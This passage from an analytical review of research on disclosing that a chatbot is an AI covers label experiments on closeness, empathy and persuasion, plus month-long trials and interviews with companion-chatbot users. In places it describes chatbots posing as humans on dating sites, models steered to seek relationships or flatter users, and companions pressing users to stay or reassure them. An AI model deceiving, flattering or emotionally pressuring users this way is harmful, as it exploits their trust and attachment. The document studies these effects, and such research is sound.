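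A user deceived by a chatbot on a dating site has not agreed to the deception, even if the site's terms say that some profiles may be automated. Miller and colleagues discuss a similar line in a drug study, which told participants that some information "may be inaccurate". They call this an understatement at best, because the researchers were going to lie to some participants. The site has less excuse for being vague, because revealing the exact deception may ruin an experiment, while labelling a profile as AI loses the site only the customers who would not have written to an AI.

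*May Stakeholders be Involved in Design Without Informed Consent* applies objections raised against deceptive research to product design, including the objection that deception violates people's right to choose whether to take part. On that view, a company owes the deceived user a disclosure because she is making choices without it, such as what to confide in Daniel and whether to turn down a date with someone else. The company has to tell her before she makes those choices, even if she would have made the same ones, felt the same about him and never been angry at finding out.

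Theo's user already knows that truth. The company may still owe her an honest account of anything outside the story she chose, such as whether it designed Theo to make leaving difficult.

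## Experiments that label the partner as human or AI

Lawmakers expect disclosure to protect people, for instance by making them feel less close to a chatbot, confide in it less or resist its persuasion. Psychologists can test these expectations by telling some people that their partner is an AI and others that it is human, then comparing the two groups.

### Separating the words from the label

If people who chat with an AI feel less close to their partner than people who chat with a human, the reason could be what the AI writes or their knowledge that it is an AI. Comparing the two groups isn't enough to separate these effects.

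Label experiments separate the effect of who wrote a reply from the effect of who readers think wrote it. Researchers collect replies from humans and from an AI, then randomly tell each participant that a human or an AI wrote the ones they read. Some people who read the AI's replies are therefore told that a human wrote them, while others are told the truth. Researchers can do the same with the human replies.

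Participants who read AI replies labeled as human are deceived users until the experiment ends, while those who read the same replies labeled as AI are informed users. Comparing the two groups therefore gives a good estimate of the effect of an accurate notice at the start of a conversation. Some experiments leave out human-written replies and compare only these two groups.

### Closeness after fifteen minutes

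Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, tested 492 German university students. The researchers used the Fast Friends Procedure, which psychologists designed to bring strangers together quickly. Two partners take turns answering the same increasingly personal questions, such as what their most treasured memory is or what they value most in a friendship. The exchange took about 15 minutes. Some students made small talk instead.

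No partner was actually present. The researchers had collected the human answers from students in a laboratory. They got the AI answers from PaLM 2, the model behind Google's Bard chatbot at the time, with a one-sentence prompt to invent six typical students and answer as each. To make the exchange seem live, they kept participants in a virtual waiting room for 50 seconds and sometimes delayed an answer by a few seconds. Participants then rated how close they felt to the partner by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, with the overlap increasing from picture to picture.

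In the first study, everyone believed the partner was human. After the personal questions, students who had read the AI's answers averaged 4.48 out of nine and those who had read human answers averaged 3.85, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. After small talk, students who had read human answers averaged higher, 4.33 to 3.82, but this difference was not statistically significant.

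Kleinert and colleagues had predicted that humans would do better than the AI, especially on personal questions. They think the AI did well because its answers were more personal. It used more words about the self, emotions and other people, and participants felt closer to partners who used more of these words.

In the second study, the researchers told another 170 students that the partner was an AI and gave them the same personal questions. The table compares these students with those who thought the partner was human. The two approximate figures are calculated from the published averages.

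| | Told the partner was human | Told the partner was an AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers | 4.48 | about 3.7 |
| Human answers | 3.85 | about 3.7 |
| Both together | 4.17 | 3.72 |

Overall, the AI label lowered closeness by 0.45 points, or about a quarter of a standard deviation. The paper's full title adds that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human", which goes further than the evidence. On average, the label seems to have lowered closeness more for the AI's answers than for the human ones, but the difference between the two effects was not significant (*p* = 0.155).

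Students grew closer to the partner even when they thought it was an AI. They had also rated closeness before the personal questions, when they knew little more than the partner's name, age, home and subject. From then on, closeness rose by 1.03 points among students who thought the partner was an AI and by 1.21 among those who thought it was human. That difference of 0.18 points is less than half of the final gap of 0.45, so the label seems to have created most of the gap before the personal questions began.

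Students who thought the partner was an AI also wrote a little less, 182 words on average instead of 198. Kleinert and colleagues take this as a sign that these students were less motivated. Students who wrote more felt closer to the partner, but feeling closer may have led them to write more.

The experiment differs from a companion app in several ways. The researchers fixed the partner's answers in advance, so the partner never responded to what participants wrote. PaLM 2 was already outdated when the paper appeared, and newer models might have done better. The participants were students aged 18 to 35, and the researchers excluded people with mental health problems, one of the groups lawmakers worry about most. The AI label also clashed with the answers, which described a student's life. People may be put off when an AI describes a treasured childhood memory, because they know it had no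 childhood. A chatbot that did not invent a past would avoid this problem.

The study also deceived its participants, and Kleinert and colleagues debriefed them by email two weeks after data collection ended, telling them who had really written the answers. A student who took part on the first day would have waited nearly four months. Students who had felt close to an invented person were then in much the same position as a deceived user who learns the truth. The paper reports no ratings of closeness after the email, so we don't know whether the feeling had lasted until then or how learning the truth affected it.

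Szczuka, Mühl and colleagues (2026), in *10 questions to fall in love with a chatbot*, showed 307 people a dating profile with ten answers to personal questions. An AI wrote all the answers, but the researchers presented the possible partner as either human or AI. The label made no significant difference to closeness or intimate interest, but how good and how human people found the answers did matter.

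The two results do not necessarily conflict, because with samples of this size one study can easily find a small effect that another misses. If Szczuka and colleagues split their sample evenly, they had only slightly more than a 50% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one Kleinert and colleagues found. Kleinert and colleagues' own chance was not much better.

### Feeling heard and cared for

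More experiments have tested how people judge a sympathetic reply. In an early one, *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024), people described a difficult situation and read a reply from either a person or Microsoft's Bing Chat. The AI's replies made people feel more heard than the human replies did. But people felt less heard when they believed an AI had written the reply.

These two effects roughly cancelled out. Yin and colleagues' participants felt equally heard by a human and an AI when both were labelled accurately, according to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025). Similarly, in the closeness experiment, AI answers labelled as AI scored about 3.7 and human answers labelled as human scored 3.85. An informed user may therefore lose the extra warmth that a deceived user feels, but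 still feel about as close to the chatbot as to a human stranger.

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people. In the first study, participants described a recent emotional experience, waited a minute and read a reply. An AI wrote every reply, but half the participants thought theirs came from another participant. Those who knew an AI had written the reply found it 0.34 standard deviations less empathic.

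Zhao (2025) repeated this study with a newer model in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*. The difference was somewhat larger, at 0.47 standard deviations, among the 272 people in the final analysis. Even so, people who knew the reply came from an AI rated its empathy above eight out of ten on average.

The label affected some parts of empathy more than others. In Zhao's study, it reduced people's sense that the writer shared their feelings or cared about them, but made no significant difference to how well they thought the reply showed an understanding of their feelings. Rubin and colleagues likewise found that the label effect came mainly from replies that emphasised shared feeling and care.

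Some people evidently conclude from the label alone that an AI cares less, which matters for the user who thinks her companion misses her. But those people have only a stranger's reply to go on. A user with months of affectionate messages has what she sees as much more evidence that her companion does care.

Participants in Rubin and colleagues' studies also found a supposedly human reply less empathic when they thought AI had been involved. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis and colleagues, 2024) tested this with explicit labels. In its first study, about 1,050 people rated medical advice labelled as coming from a human, an AI, or a human with AI help. Compared with the human label, the AI label lowered the advice's perceived empathy by 0.27 standard deviations, and the mixed label lowered it by almost the same amount. A dating site that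 labels a real man's profile "written with AI" might therefore make him seem about as unempathic as a chatbot.

### A weak label that some people forget

Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026) concluded in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* that people are less biased against AI-labelled text than earlier work suggested. In their first experiment, participants read advice to a friend facing a breakup. The researchers used the 50 texts by people and the 50 by GPT-4 that earlier readers had judged most human. They told some participants that a human had written the advice, told others that an AI had, and told the rest nothing about its author.

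Who wrote the advice affected participants' ratings more than the label did. They rated GPT-4's advice 4.02 out of five for quality and the human advice 3.58, a difference of 0.41 standard deviations. The AI label had no significant effect on quality ratings or on any of the three kinds of empathy the researchers measured.

Participants still rated the quality of GPT-4's advice lower, as expected, when it was labeled as AI (3.91 on average) than when it was labeled as human (4.13). The difference is a little over a fifth of a standard deviation, close to what Reis and colleagues found. Festor and colleagues also used a stricter threshold for significance than most psychologists do. Their experiment is better evidence for a small effect than for no effect.

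With no label, GPT-4's advice averaged 4.08, almost the same as with a human label. If that pattern holds for chatbots, a company that says nothing gets most of the benefit of claiming its chatbot is human, without lying. That supports requiring disclosure rather than only banning false claims, although these texts had an unusually human tone.

Festor and colleagues told participants about the author three times during a task that took about nine minutes, but excluded 288 of 931 people because they could not correctly recall their instructions. Random assignment should have put about 310 people in each group. After the exclusions, 268 remained in the AI group, 218 in the human group and 155 in the group without a label. The AI label was therefore the easiest to remember, but roughly one in seven people who saw it seem to have got it wrong. Online participants who earn £1 for a survey may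 be less attentive than someone talking about her own breakup, but it would be unwise to assume that every user who has seen a notice knows what it said.

### People who chose the AI

Most label experiments randomly assign people to an AI or a human. Users of companion chatbots have usually chosen an AI, which may change how they react to knowing it is one. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* makes a similar criticism of earlier research and finds that people can prefer one source of empathy while rating the other higher.

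Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with a human or an AI. To test the effect of choice, they then assigned partners at random, regardless of the answer, so some people got the kind of partner they wanted and others did not. All participants knew whether their partner was a human or an AI. They chatted by text for five minutes with either another participant or an AI (GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in another).

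People rated the AI's support as better than a human's only if they had chosen the AI. But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it in future, whichever partner they had originally wanted, and even though they knew it was an AI.

These studies can't isolate the effect of the label, because the human and the AI also wrote different things. They still give a reason to expect a weaker label effect among companion users than among randomly assigned students, because people who wanted to talk to an AI are unlikely to be disappointed when told they are talking to one.

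### Learning the source after reading

In nearly all of these experiments, people knew the supposed source before they judged the reply, whereas a debriefing comes afterwards. The closest equivalent to a debriefing is a small experiment in *The illusion of empathy* (Dorigoni and Giardino, 2025).

In one experiment, 120 people imagined a woman named Anna, who was in hospital either because she had just had her first child or because she was dying. They read a note that came with flowers from her friend Roberta and said, "I'm with you with all my heart." They rated the note for creativity, authenticity and respect. Then they learned that Roberta had written it herself, had used ChatGPT, or had asked the florist to write it, and rated it again.

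When participants learned that ChatGPT had written the note, its average authenticity rating fell from 3.78 out of five to 2.08, a far bigger drop than any in the experiments that gave the label first. But the rating fell almost as far, from 3.80 to 2.15, when they learned that the florist had written it. When they learned that Roberta had written it herself, the rating rose from 3.83 to 4.35. Participants seem to have minded mainly that Roberta had not written the note, and cared little whether a machine or a stranger had.

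The size of the drop is hard to interpret. The study asked participants whether a note signed by Roberta was authentic just after telling them that somebody else wrote it, which is close to asking who wrote it. Participants also rated the same words twice with only the author changed, so they could have guessed what the researchers were interested in. And because Anna, the patient, was imaginary, the study didn't measure how a real recipient would feel about the note or the flowers.

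A woman who learns that "Daniel" is a chatbot learns something worse than Anna did. Anna's friend Roberta exists and did send flowers, even if the words weren't her own, whereas no friend sent Daniel's messages. The experiment gives some reason to think that people sharply revise their view of a message when they learn its source late, but it cannot show how much of her affection for Daniel the woman would lose.

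### Liking an AI that resembles the user

If the AI label has only a modest effect, how a company designs its chatbot may matter more. *Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits* (Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues, 2026) tests one design choice on people who knew throughout that they were talking to an AI.

In their third experiment, 100 people filled in a personality questionnaire and then chatted with two versions of GPT-4.1, one imitating their personality and the other its opposite. Afterwards they rated each version on questions such as how similar and how distant it had felt, whether it had understood them and whether they would chat with it again. They felt 0.57 standard deviations more affinity with the version that resembled them, and 64% preferred it. In the first experiment, more anxious people felt more affinity with a version of GPT-4 that imitated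 anxiety, although participants as a whole preferred the calm one.

Resemblance may not fully explain the effect, because the version that matched the user's personality also wrote more positive messages, which some people may have found more pleasant. The researchers had also told participants that the aim was to see whether they would get along with the AI "if it were a real person", which invited them to set aside their knowledge that it was an AI. Because nobody thought the partner was human, the experiment doesn't show whether an AI label would have weakened the effect.

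It does show that people who know they are talking to an AI still respond to its personality, and a company can adjust that personality for each user. Kleinert and colleagues' results suggest that a chatbot could also increase closeness by telling personal stories about itself. Companies could use either method and still display every notice the law requires.

### Confiding in a machine that won't judge

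People may well confide more once they know that a chatbot is not human, though lawmakers might expect the opposite. In 2014 Gale Lucas and colleagues had people talk to an animated interviewer on a screen. They were more willing to reveal personal matters if they believed the interviewer was automated than if they believed a person was operating it.

Raveendhran and Foulk (2026), in *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, attribute such findings to what people expect of an AI. In their pilot study, 199 Americans expected AI systems to have much less capacity for empathy than humans, but also to be much less likely to judge them. Someone who is ashamed of what she has to say may gladly accept less empathy in exchange for less judgment.

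In the first main study, 600 employed Americans imagined arriving late for work because of a traffic jam and listened to a recording of a rude supervisor. They then wrote about this to what they believed was either a coworker or an AI system, and everyone heard the same recorded words of support. Those who thought the support came from an AI were less afraid of being judged (by 0.44 standard deviations) and less anxious (by 0.57) than those who thought it came from a coworker.

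A coworker might gossip, so a second study with 1,099 people added a stranger from a support hotline. Participants feared the AI's judgement less than that of either human. Those who thought they had heard from an AI were also 0.30 standard deviations less anxious than the two human groups combined. Raveendhran and Foulk ran both studies in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the supervisor was imaginary. In 2023 they found the same pattern when people discussed real bad experiences with a live human or AI. In that study, however, the human and AI partners also wrote different things.

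In these studies the AI label made people feel better, although the experiments on empathy suggest that it makes the same words seem less caring. Someone can find a reply less caring and still be relieved that nobody is judging them. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether the person wants sympathy or wants to disclose something embarrassing.

Raveendhran and Foulk measured fear of judgement, not how much people confided. Kleinert and colleagues measured confiding as the share of words about the self, emotions and other people. This share was practically the same, at 34.1%, whether students thought the partner was an AI or a human. Those who thought it was an AI wrote slightly less, so they may have shared slightly less in total. The measure is crude, because a sentence like "I love my friends" scores high but reveals almost nothing.

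Confiding also seems to help people to a similar degree whether they think they are talking to a human or an AI. In 2018 Annabell Ho, Jeff Hancock and Adam Miner studied people who talked about their emotions for 25 minutes. According to a summary by Ovsyannikova and colleagues, participants had a range of benefits that did not depend on which kind of partner they believed they had.

A notice can't be relied on to make users more guarded, and it may make some less guarded, which is a problem if the aim is to protect their privacy. Before any conversation, participants in Shi and colleagues' study rated an AI as slightly more confidential than a human listener. A user who opens up because no person is listening may not consider that the company could be storing what she writes, and a notice that the chatbot is an AI doesn't correct that oversight.

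### Whether labels weaken persuasion

A label that makes a chatbot seem less caring may not make it less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos and colleagues (2025) showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies. They told some participants that an AI had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. Most people believed the labels. The messages changed participants' views by nearly ten percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference to that change.

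Labels do affect whether people believe factual claims. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. When a headline was labelled as AI-generated, people thought it was less accurate and were less willing to share it, even if it was true or a human had written it. Reis and colleagues found that an AI label made medical advice seem 0.28 standard deviations less reliable, and Festor and colleagues report that it made people less willing to follow such advice.

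One possible explanation is that readers can judge a policy argument for themselves, whoever wrote it, but have to rely on the source for a headline or a diagnosis. If so, disclosure would help keep people from trusting a chatbot's advice just because it seems to come from a person. But it would also make people doubt good advice, as Altay and Gilardi's participants doubted true headlines.

The messages in these experiments were policy arguments and headlines, which don't resemble the persuasion that worries critics of companion chatbots. When Theo, a companion chatbot, asks a user to stay a little longer because he will be lonely, he gives her no argument or fact to check. If the request works, it works because she is fond of him. These experiments cannot show whether a label would make it easier for her to end the conversation.

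### From a first meeting to an established bond

The table gives the main estimates for first encounters, in standard deviations. Where a paper reports only averages, the estimate is approximate.

| Experiment | What people rated | Change under an AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Kleinert and colleagues | Closeness after 15 minutes | Down about 0.25 |
| Szczuka and colleagues | Closeness to a dating profile | No significant change |
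| Rubin and colleagues, first study | Empathy of a reply to their own experience | Down 0.34 |
| Zhao | The same | Down 0.47 |
| Reis and colleagues | Empathy of medical advice | Down 0.27 |
| Festor and colleagues | Quality of GPT-4's breakup advice | Down about 0.2, label effect not significant |
| Raveendhran and Foulk, first study | Fear of being judged | Down 0.44 |

A typical loss of warmth is therefore between a fifth and a half of a standard deviation. With a difference of that size, the ratings of people who see the label overlap considerably with the ratings of those who don't. In Rubin and colleagues' first study, the difference was 0.34 standard deviations. If we picked one person at random from each group, the person who knew that the reply came from an AI would give it the higher rating about four times in ten.

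The experiments measured closeness to a stranger or the impression made by a single reply, and eight answers from an invented student are too few for anyone to become attached. The results therefore don't support the prediction that a notice would make people who already have a relationship with a chatbot feel a quarter of a standard deviation less close to it.

The label experiments compare people who know from the start that their partner is an AI with people who never find out during the experiment, so their results apply mainly to a deceived user's early conversations. A woman who learns the truth after three months belongs to neither group. Her feelings have had time to grow, and she has to reinterpret every message she has received. The drop in authenticity that Dorigoni and Giardino found suggests that finding out late can have a larger effect, but their participants had no feelings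 for Roberta.

The comparison is even less apt for a user who was told at the start that she was talking to an AI, because any effect the label had on her came before she grew attached. In Kleinert and colleagues' experiment, most of the label's effect seems to have come before the personal questions, and people who knew they were talking to an AI then grew closer to it almost as fast as the others did. Companion users also chose an AI, so the label may have mattered less to them from the beginning.

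To test a reminder, researchers would have to remind only half of a group of people who already know they are talking to an AI. None of these experiments did that. They support a notice at the start of a user's first conversation, but provide almost no evidence about later reminders, such as one that appears three hours into the user's two-hundredth conversation.

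## Trials and interviews with people who know their companion is AI

Most label experiments end within minutes, which is too soon for attachment to form. Other researchers have followed people through weeks or months of conversation with a chatbot they know is an AI. Some of these people become attached to it, so knowing is not enough to prevent attachment. But because everyone in the trials knew from the start, the trials can't show how much more attached people would have become if they had believed the chatbot was human.

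To find that out, researchers would have to make half their participants believe for several weeks that they were confiding in a person, and then debrief them. Ethical guidance discourages deception across several sessions, so nobody is likely to run such a trial.

### A month with warmer and colder models

The largest trial tested how the chatbot's behaviour affects attachment. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025). The weekly questionnaires used the term "the AI" for the chatbot.

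Kirk and colleagues varied how strongly an open model, Llama 3.1, sought a relationship with the user. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, which it processes in a series of layers. The researchers compared thousands of paired replies, one that sought a relationship and one that avoided it, to find a steering vector, a list of numbers that makes the model seek a relationship more when added at a chosen layer. They multiplied this vector by -1, -0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 before adding it. At 1, the model joked, simulated emotion, shared things about itself and claimed to have lived experience. At -1, it was cold and formal.

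A written instruction to be friendly would have been simpler, but users can get a model to stop following an instruction. In simulated tests, strongly steered models did not change their manner even when a user asked them to.

People who talked to relationship-seeking models (*λ* above zero) rated their first conversation 11 points more engaging, on a scale from 0 to 100, than people who talked to relationship-avoiding models (*λ* below zero). By the twentieth conversation the gap was only four points, partly because people had come to find the relationship-seeking models less engaging and partly because they had come to find the relationship-avoiding models more engaging.

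The main measure of attachment was how sad participants felt each Friday that the week's conversations were over. People with relationship-seeking models averaged six points higher. Sadness was greatest when relationship-seeking was set to a moderate 0.5 and lower at the maximum, perhaps because an AI that gushes and claims a human past puts people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was at about 0.28, already fairly close to the setting that produced the most attachment.

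Sadness also rose by about two points a week across all the models, and somewhat faster for the relationship-seeking ones, while people's sense that the AI understood them declined. Kirk and colleagues conclude that "wanting" had separated from "liking", as it does in some addictions. However, most of the rise came in the final week, when the question about sadness referred to losing the AI permanently instead of for a weekend, so the rise doesn't show that attachment grew steadily through the month. The difference between warm and cold models is stronger evidence, because both groups faced the same ending.

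After the last session, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of a separate group who had talked to it only once, though the researchers did not assign people to the two groups at random. Among those who said goodbye to the coldest model, 16% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other models.

Kirk and colleagues also randomly assigned people to discuss either their emotional and personal lives or British government policy. The table compares the effect of the topic with that of the model's manner, in points out of 100.

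| What people rated | Relationship-seeking instead of relationship-avoiding model | Emotional instead of political topics |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Relying on the AI | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort with confiding | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Seeing the AI as a friend, not a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |
| Intending to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |

The model's manner mainly affected how people saw the AI, while the topic had more effect on how much they relied on it and confided in it. The effect on reliance is partly due to how reliance was measured. One question was whether people had used the AI's information or acted on its advice, and a policy debate offers much less advice to act on than a talk about one's marriage. The effect of the model's manner is also hard to interpret. The relationship-seeking models were more sycophantic, meaning more likely to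 tell users what they wanted to hear, so people may have become attached to the flattery as much as to the friendliness.

Giving the AI a memory of earlier conversations made little difference to most outcomes, although people clearly noticed it.

### Signs of dependence and changes in belief

Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of participants as showing signs of forming a dependency, because they became sadder at parting while liking the AI less. That figure presumably includes many people whose ratings barely moved, since the researchers sorted every participant into one of four patterns. It also doesn't show emotional dependence in the sense of reliance that people find hard to control. The difference between the groups is more informative. For every 23 people who got a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more showed the pattern. When they also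 discussed emotional topics, it was about one more for every 11.

A month of conversations with a relationship-seeking model neither helped nor harmed people's emotional health on average, and the confidence interval rules out an effect larger than about 0.05 standard deviations in either direction. The conversations also had no significant effect on loneliness and social connection. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than that of people who debated policy, a surprising but very small difference.

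Relationship-seeking models also raised participants' belief that AI systems are actually conscious and have feelings by about five points, even though participants knew they were talking to an AI. Most still thought that AI systems are not conscious and do not have feelings. A single conversation had no such effect a month later.

### Trials that found less

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, had 981 people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned people to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal, non-personal or open-ended topics. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) says the trial found that voice and topic influenced emotional dependence. But in their revised abstract of October 2025, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects of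 any of these assignments.

People who chose to use ChatGPT more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. The researchers did not control this extra use, so it may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have chosen to talk to ChatGPT more. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether a month of ChatGPT was good or bad for people overall.

Fang and colleagues' result does not contradict the finding that emotional topics increase reliance, because taking someone's advice is much milder than depending on them. Kirk and colleagues also had about a thousand people for each kind of topic, three times as many as Fang and colleagues, so they could detect smaller effects.

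*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) draws on the same 981 people to argue that ordinary use can lead to dependence. In both the personal and the open-ended groups, preferences for emotional support from AI changed substantially, even though nobody had instructed the chatbot to offer it. This change could be an early stage of dependence, or people may have underestimated the chatbot and corrected their opinion.

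A smaller trial, reported in Guingrich and Graziano's *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), tested an actual companion app. It assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the effect they thought the activity had on their relationships. Four weeks later, 65 people in each group answered a survey. Forty of the word-game players (62%) had kept playing after the trial, but only 14 of the Replika users (22%) had kept using the app.

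The trial shows that Replika doesn't hook everyone who tries it. But it is a poor guide to how people become attached to a companion they sought out, because the researchers chose the app for the participants and paid them to use it. They also asked participants not to share sensitive information with it, which must have limited how much they confided. And the comparison with daily word games is demanding, because each day brings a new puzzle.

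During the first two weeks, Replika users reported a greater need for someone to talk to, for support and for company than the word-game players did, but the difference had disappeared by day 21. Guingrich and Graziano interpret the early difference as a desire to connect with other people. The questions did not specify a human, though, so some participants may have wanted more time with the chatbot.

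For *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent*, Chandra and colleagues studied 149 people for five weeks and encouraged 89 of them to talk to a chatbot every day about matters such as their struggles and close relationships. According to Guingrich and Graziano, this group became more attached to the chatbot over the five weeks but not more dependent on it.

Attachment to a chatbot does not always grow with time. Guingrich and Graziano also describe a 2021 study in which Emmelyn Croes and Marjolijn Antheunis had 118 people hold seven short conversations with the chatbot Mitsuku. Over three weeks, the participants found it less appealing and confided in it less, and at the end they did not see it as a friend. Repeated conversations can bore people, and older chatbots like Mitsuku gave them less reason to keep talking than newer ones do.

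### Following users for a year

A few researchers have followed people who chose to start using a companion chatbot. In a small study, Marita Skjuve and colleagues interviewed 28 new Replika users over 12 weeks and found that their relationships with the chatbot deepened gradually, much as human ones do.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to AI characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. By then 108 had stopped using it. Of the 331 still using chatbots, 217 described their relationship with them at least partly as companionship, up from 173 at the start. People who used chatbots most intensively at the start were later more likely to confide in them and use them for companionship.

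Users who stayed heavily engaged had slightly lower wellbeing at the end of the year, and spending less time with other people in person statistically explained most of that link. This is consistent with chatbots displacing friends, but Zhang and colleagues measured time with other people only in the second survey, together with current chatbot use, so some users may instead have turned to the chatbot because a friend had moved away. Only 37% of the original sample answered both surveys, and the rest may have fared better or worse.

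A 2026 survey by Liu and colleagues, summarised in *The User-In-Context Framework*, linked more frequent use with stronger attachment. Attachment was associated with both greater wellbeing and a less clear sense of self. A single survey can't establish whether frequent use produced attachment or attached people came back more often.

### Loving someone who isn't "real"

In *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of a Reddit community for people with AI partners, one user writes, "I know he's not 'real' but I still love him." In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), which interviewed young adults, another user says, "I don't think love has to be limited to a real person." Both know what their partner is and have decided that it doesn't matter, or doesn't matter enough, so neither has a mistaken belief that a notice could correct.

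Some users also feel they have duties to their companions. *Digital Companionship* (2025), a study of Replika and ChatGPT users, describes people who protect their partner's "memories" and continuity even though they do not think the partner is real. This is perhaps understandable, since people also keep a dead parent's letters without believing that the letters have feelings.

Other users are less sure that nobody would mind if they left. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) reports interviews about companions that ask for care. One woman's companion constantly asked her to reassure him that she loved him, and she did. Another participant said that a companion that has "genuinely become emotionally invested" may be more afraid of being ignored, a belief that gives a user a reason to stay.

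People's awareness that their companion is an AI can also waver. A participant in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* recalled wondering whether their companion had "somehow come into the real world", and in hindsight called this a fixation. Someone may therefore know that Theo is an AI when a researcher asks, yet lose sight of it at other times.

These accounts cannot show how common any of this is. People who tried a companion for a week and got bored rarely volunteer for interviews about AI romance or post in a forum devoted to it. Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025), in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, note that most studies in this field rely on small convenience samples or on current users who chose to take part. The "My Boyfriend is AI" forum also prohibits discussions of whether AI is sentient, so members who believe their partners have feelings are less likely to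 say so there. This may make the community look better informed than it is.

### Sadness that comes from knowing

Some people find it painful to know that their companion is AI. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) analyses Reddit posts about Character.AI, about a fifth of which describe emotional attachment, broadly defined to include dependence. One user, upset after a chatbot claimed to be real, wrote, "I know it's not real, but I kinda wish it was real!" The claim had not fooled the user, but it had made them wish it were true. Another user had built a character to imitate a person they missed. They knew it wasn't her and felt stupid for doing it.

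A participant in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* said that his companion sometimes made remarks that reminded him she was artificial, and that realising this halfway through a chat "feels really bad". To realise it, he must have lost sight of it for a while. His account therefore gives some support both to the idea that reminders help users who lose sight of the fact and to the argument that reminders cause distress.

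People who are sad about talking to an AI are sometimes sad because they have no one else to talk to. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a participant told her companion that she was sad to be venting to an AI because "it feels like I have no one else". She was already thinking about what the chatbot was without a notice to prompt her, and disclosure could not help with her isolation.

About a third of the users in *Digital Companionship* reported negative consequences, including shame about the relationship. One man said he would not be comfortable letting his family and friends know about his Replika. He might have told them if he had thought it was a woman he met online. Knowing it was an AI meant he wasn't deceived, but it also gave him a reason to hide the relationship, which could leave him with fewer people to talk to about it.

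### When Replika changed

In February 2023 the company behind Replika removed erotic roleplay from the app. According to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), roughly half of Replika's users were in a romantic relationship with their companion. Before the update, a Replika responded in kind to sexual messages, but afterwards it replied, "let's change the subject".

Users kept their accounts and could still talk to a companion with the same name, but many felt grief and anger, and some concluded that it was no longer the same companion. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026) sums up several studies of such changes, in which users understood the loss as a deletion, a departure or a death. People also mourn when an online game or a social network closes, but they lose a place they shared with others rather than a particular partner, as a companion's user does.

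The Replika update supports what the exclusion experiments suggested, that a chatbot can hurt people by turning cold even if they know it is an AI. The update was also a rough natural experiment, because Replika's behaviour changed overnight while what users knew about its nature stayed the same, and they became distressed after the change.

Some of the anger surely came from customers who had lost a feature they were paying for. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) reviews research that tried to separate grief from disappointment. Replika users imagined losing their companion and losing other things they liked, such as an app, a brand, a game character, a car or a pet. They expected to mourn the companion more than anything else except the pet, but they did not expect to be noticeably more disappointed about losing it. These are predictions, and people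 often misjudge how they will feel.

De Freitas also compares Reddit posts about the Replika update with posts about OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4 with GPT-5. Both changes provoked a backlash, but Replika users expressed more sadness and more often described the companion's personality as lost altogether. In both groups, signs of poor mental health were more common among people who had described the chatbot as an attachment partner. Users who took the change calmly had less reason to post, so this research doesn't show how the average user reacted.

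One participant in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* confronted her companion after an update and said he hadn't been like this before. He answered that he could not promise to stay the same, because "they can fine-tune my parameters at any time". This was a fairly honest account of what he was, and more informative than any notice the law requires. She asked whether he was being dishonest now. He had told her something different earlier, so she took the explanation as a broken promise, and they argued.

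### Teenagers

Many disclosure laws are strictest for minors, but the trials by Kirk, Guingrich and Graziano enrolled only adults. Most of what researchers know about teenagers comes from surveys and online posts.

Common Sense Media, an American non-profit organisation, surveyed 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in spring 2025. In De Freitas's summary, 72% had used an AI companion at least once and 13% used one daily. A third had chosen to discuss something important with an AI instead of a person, and 31% found conversations with an AI at least as satisfying as those with friends. Use is widespread, but that does not imply attachment, which the survey did not measure.

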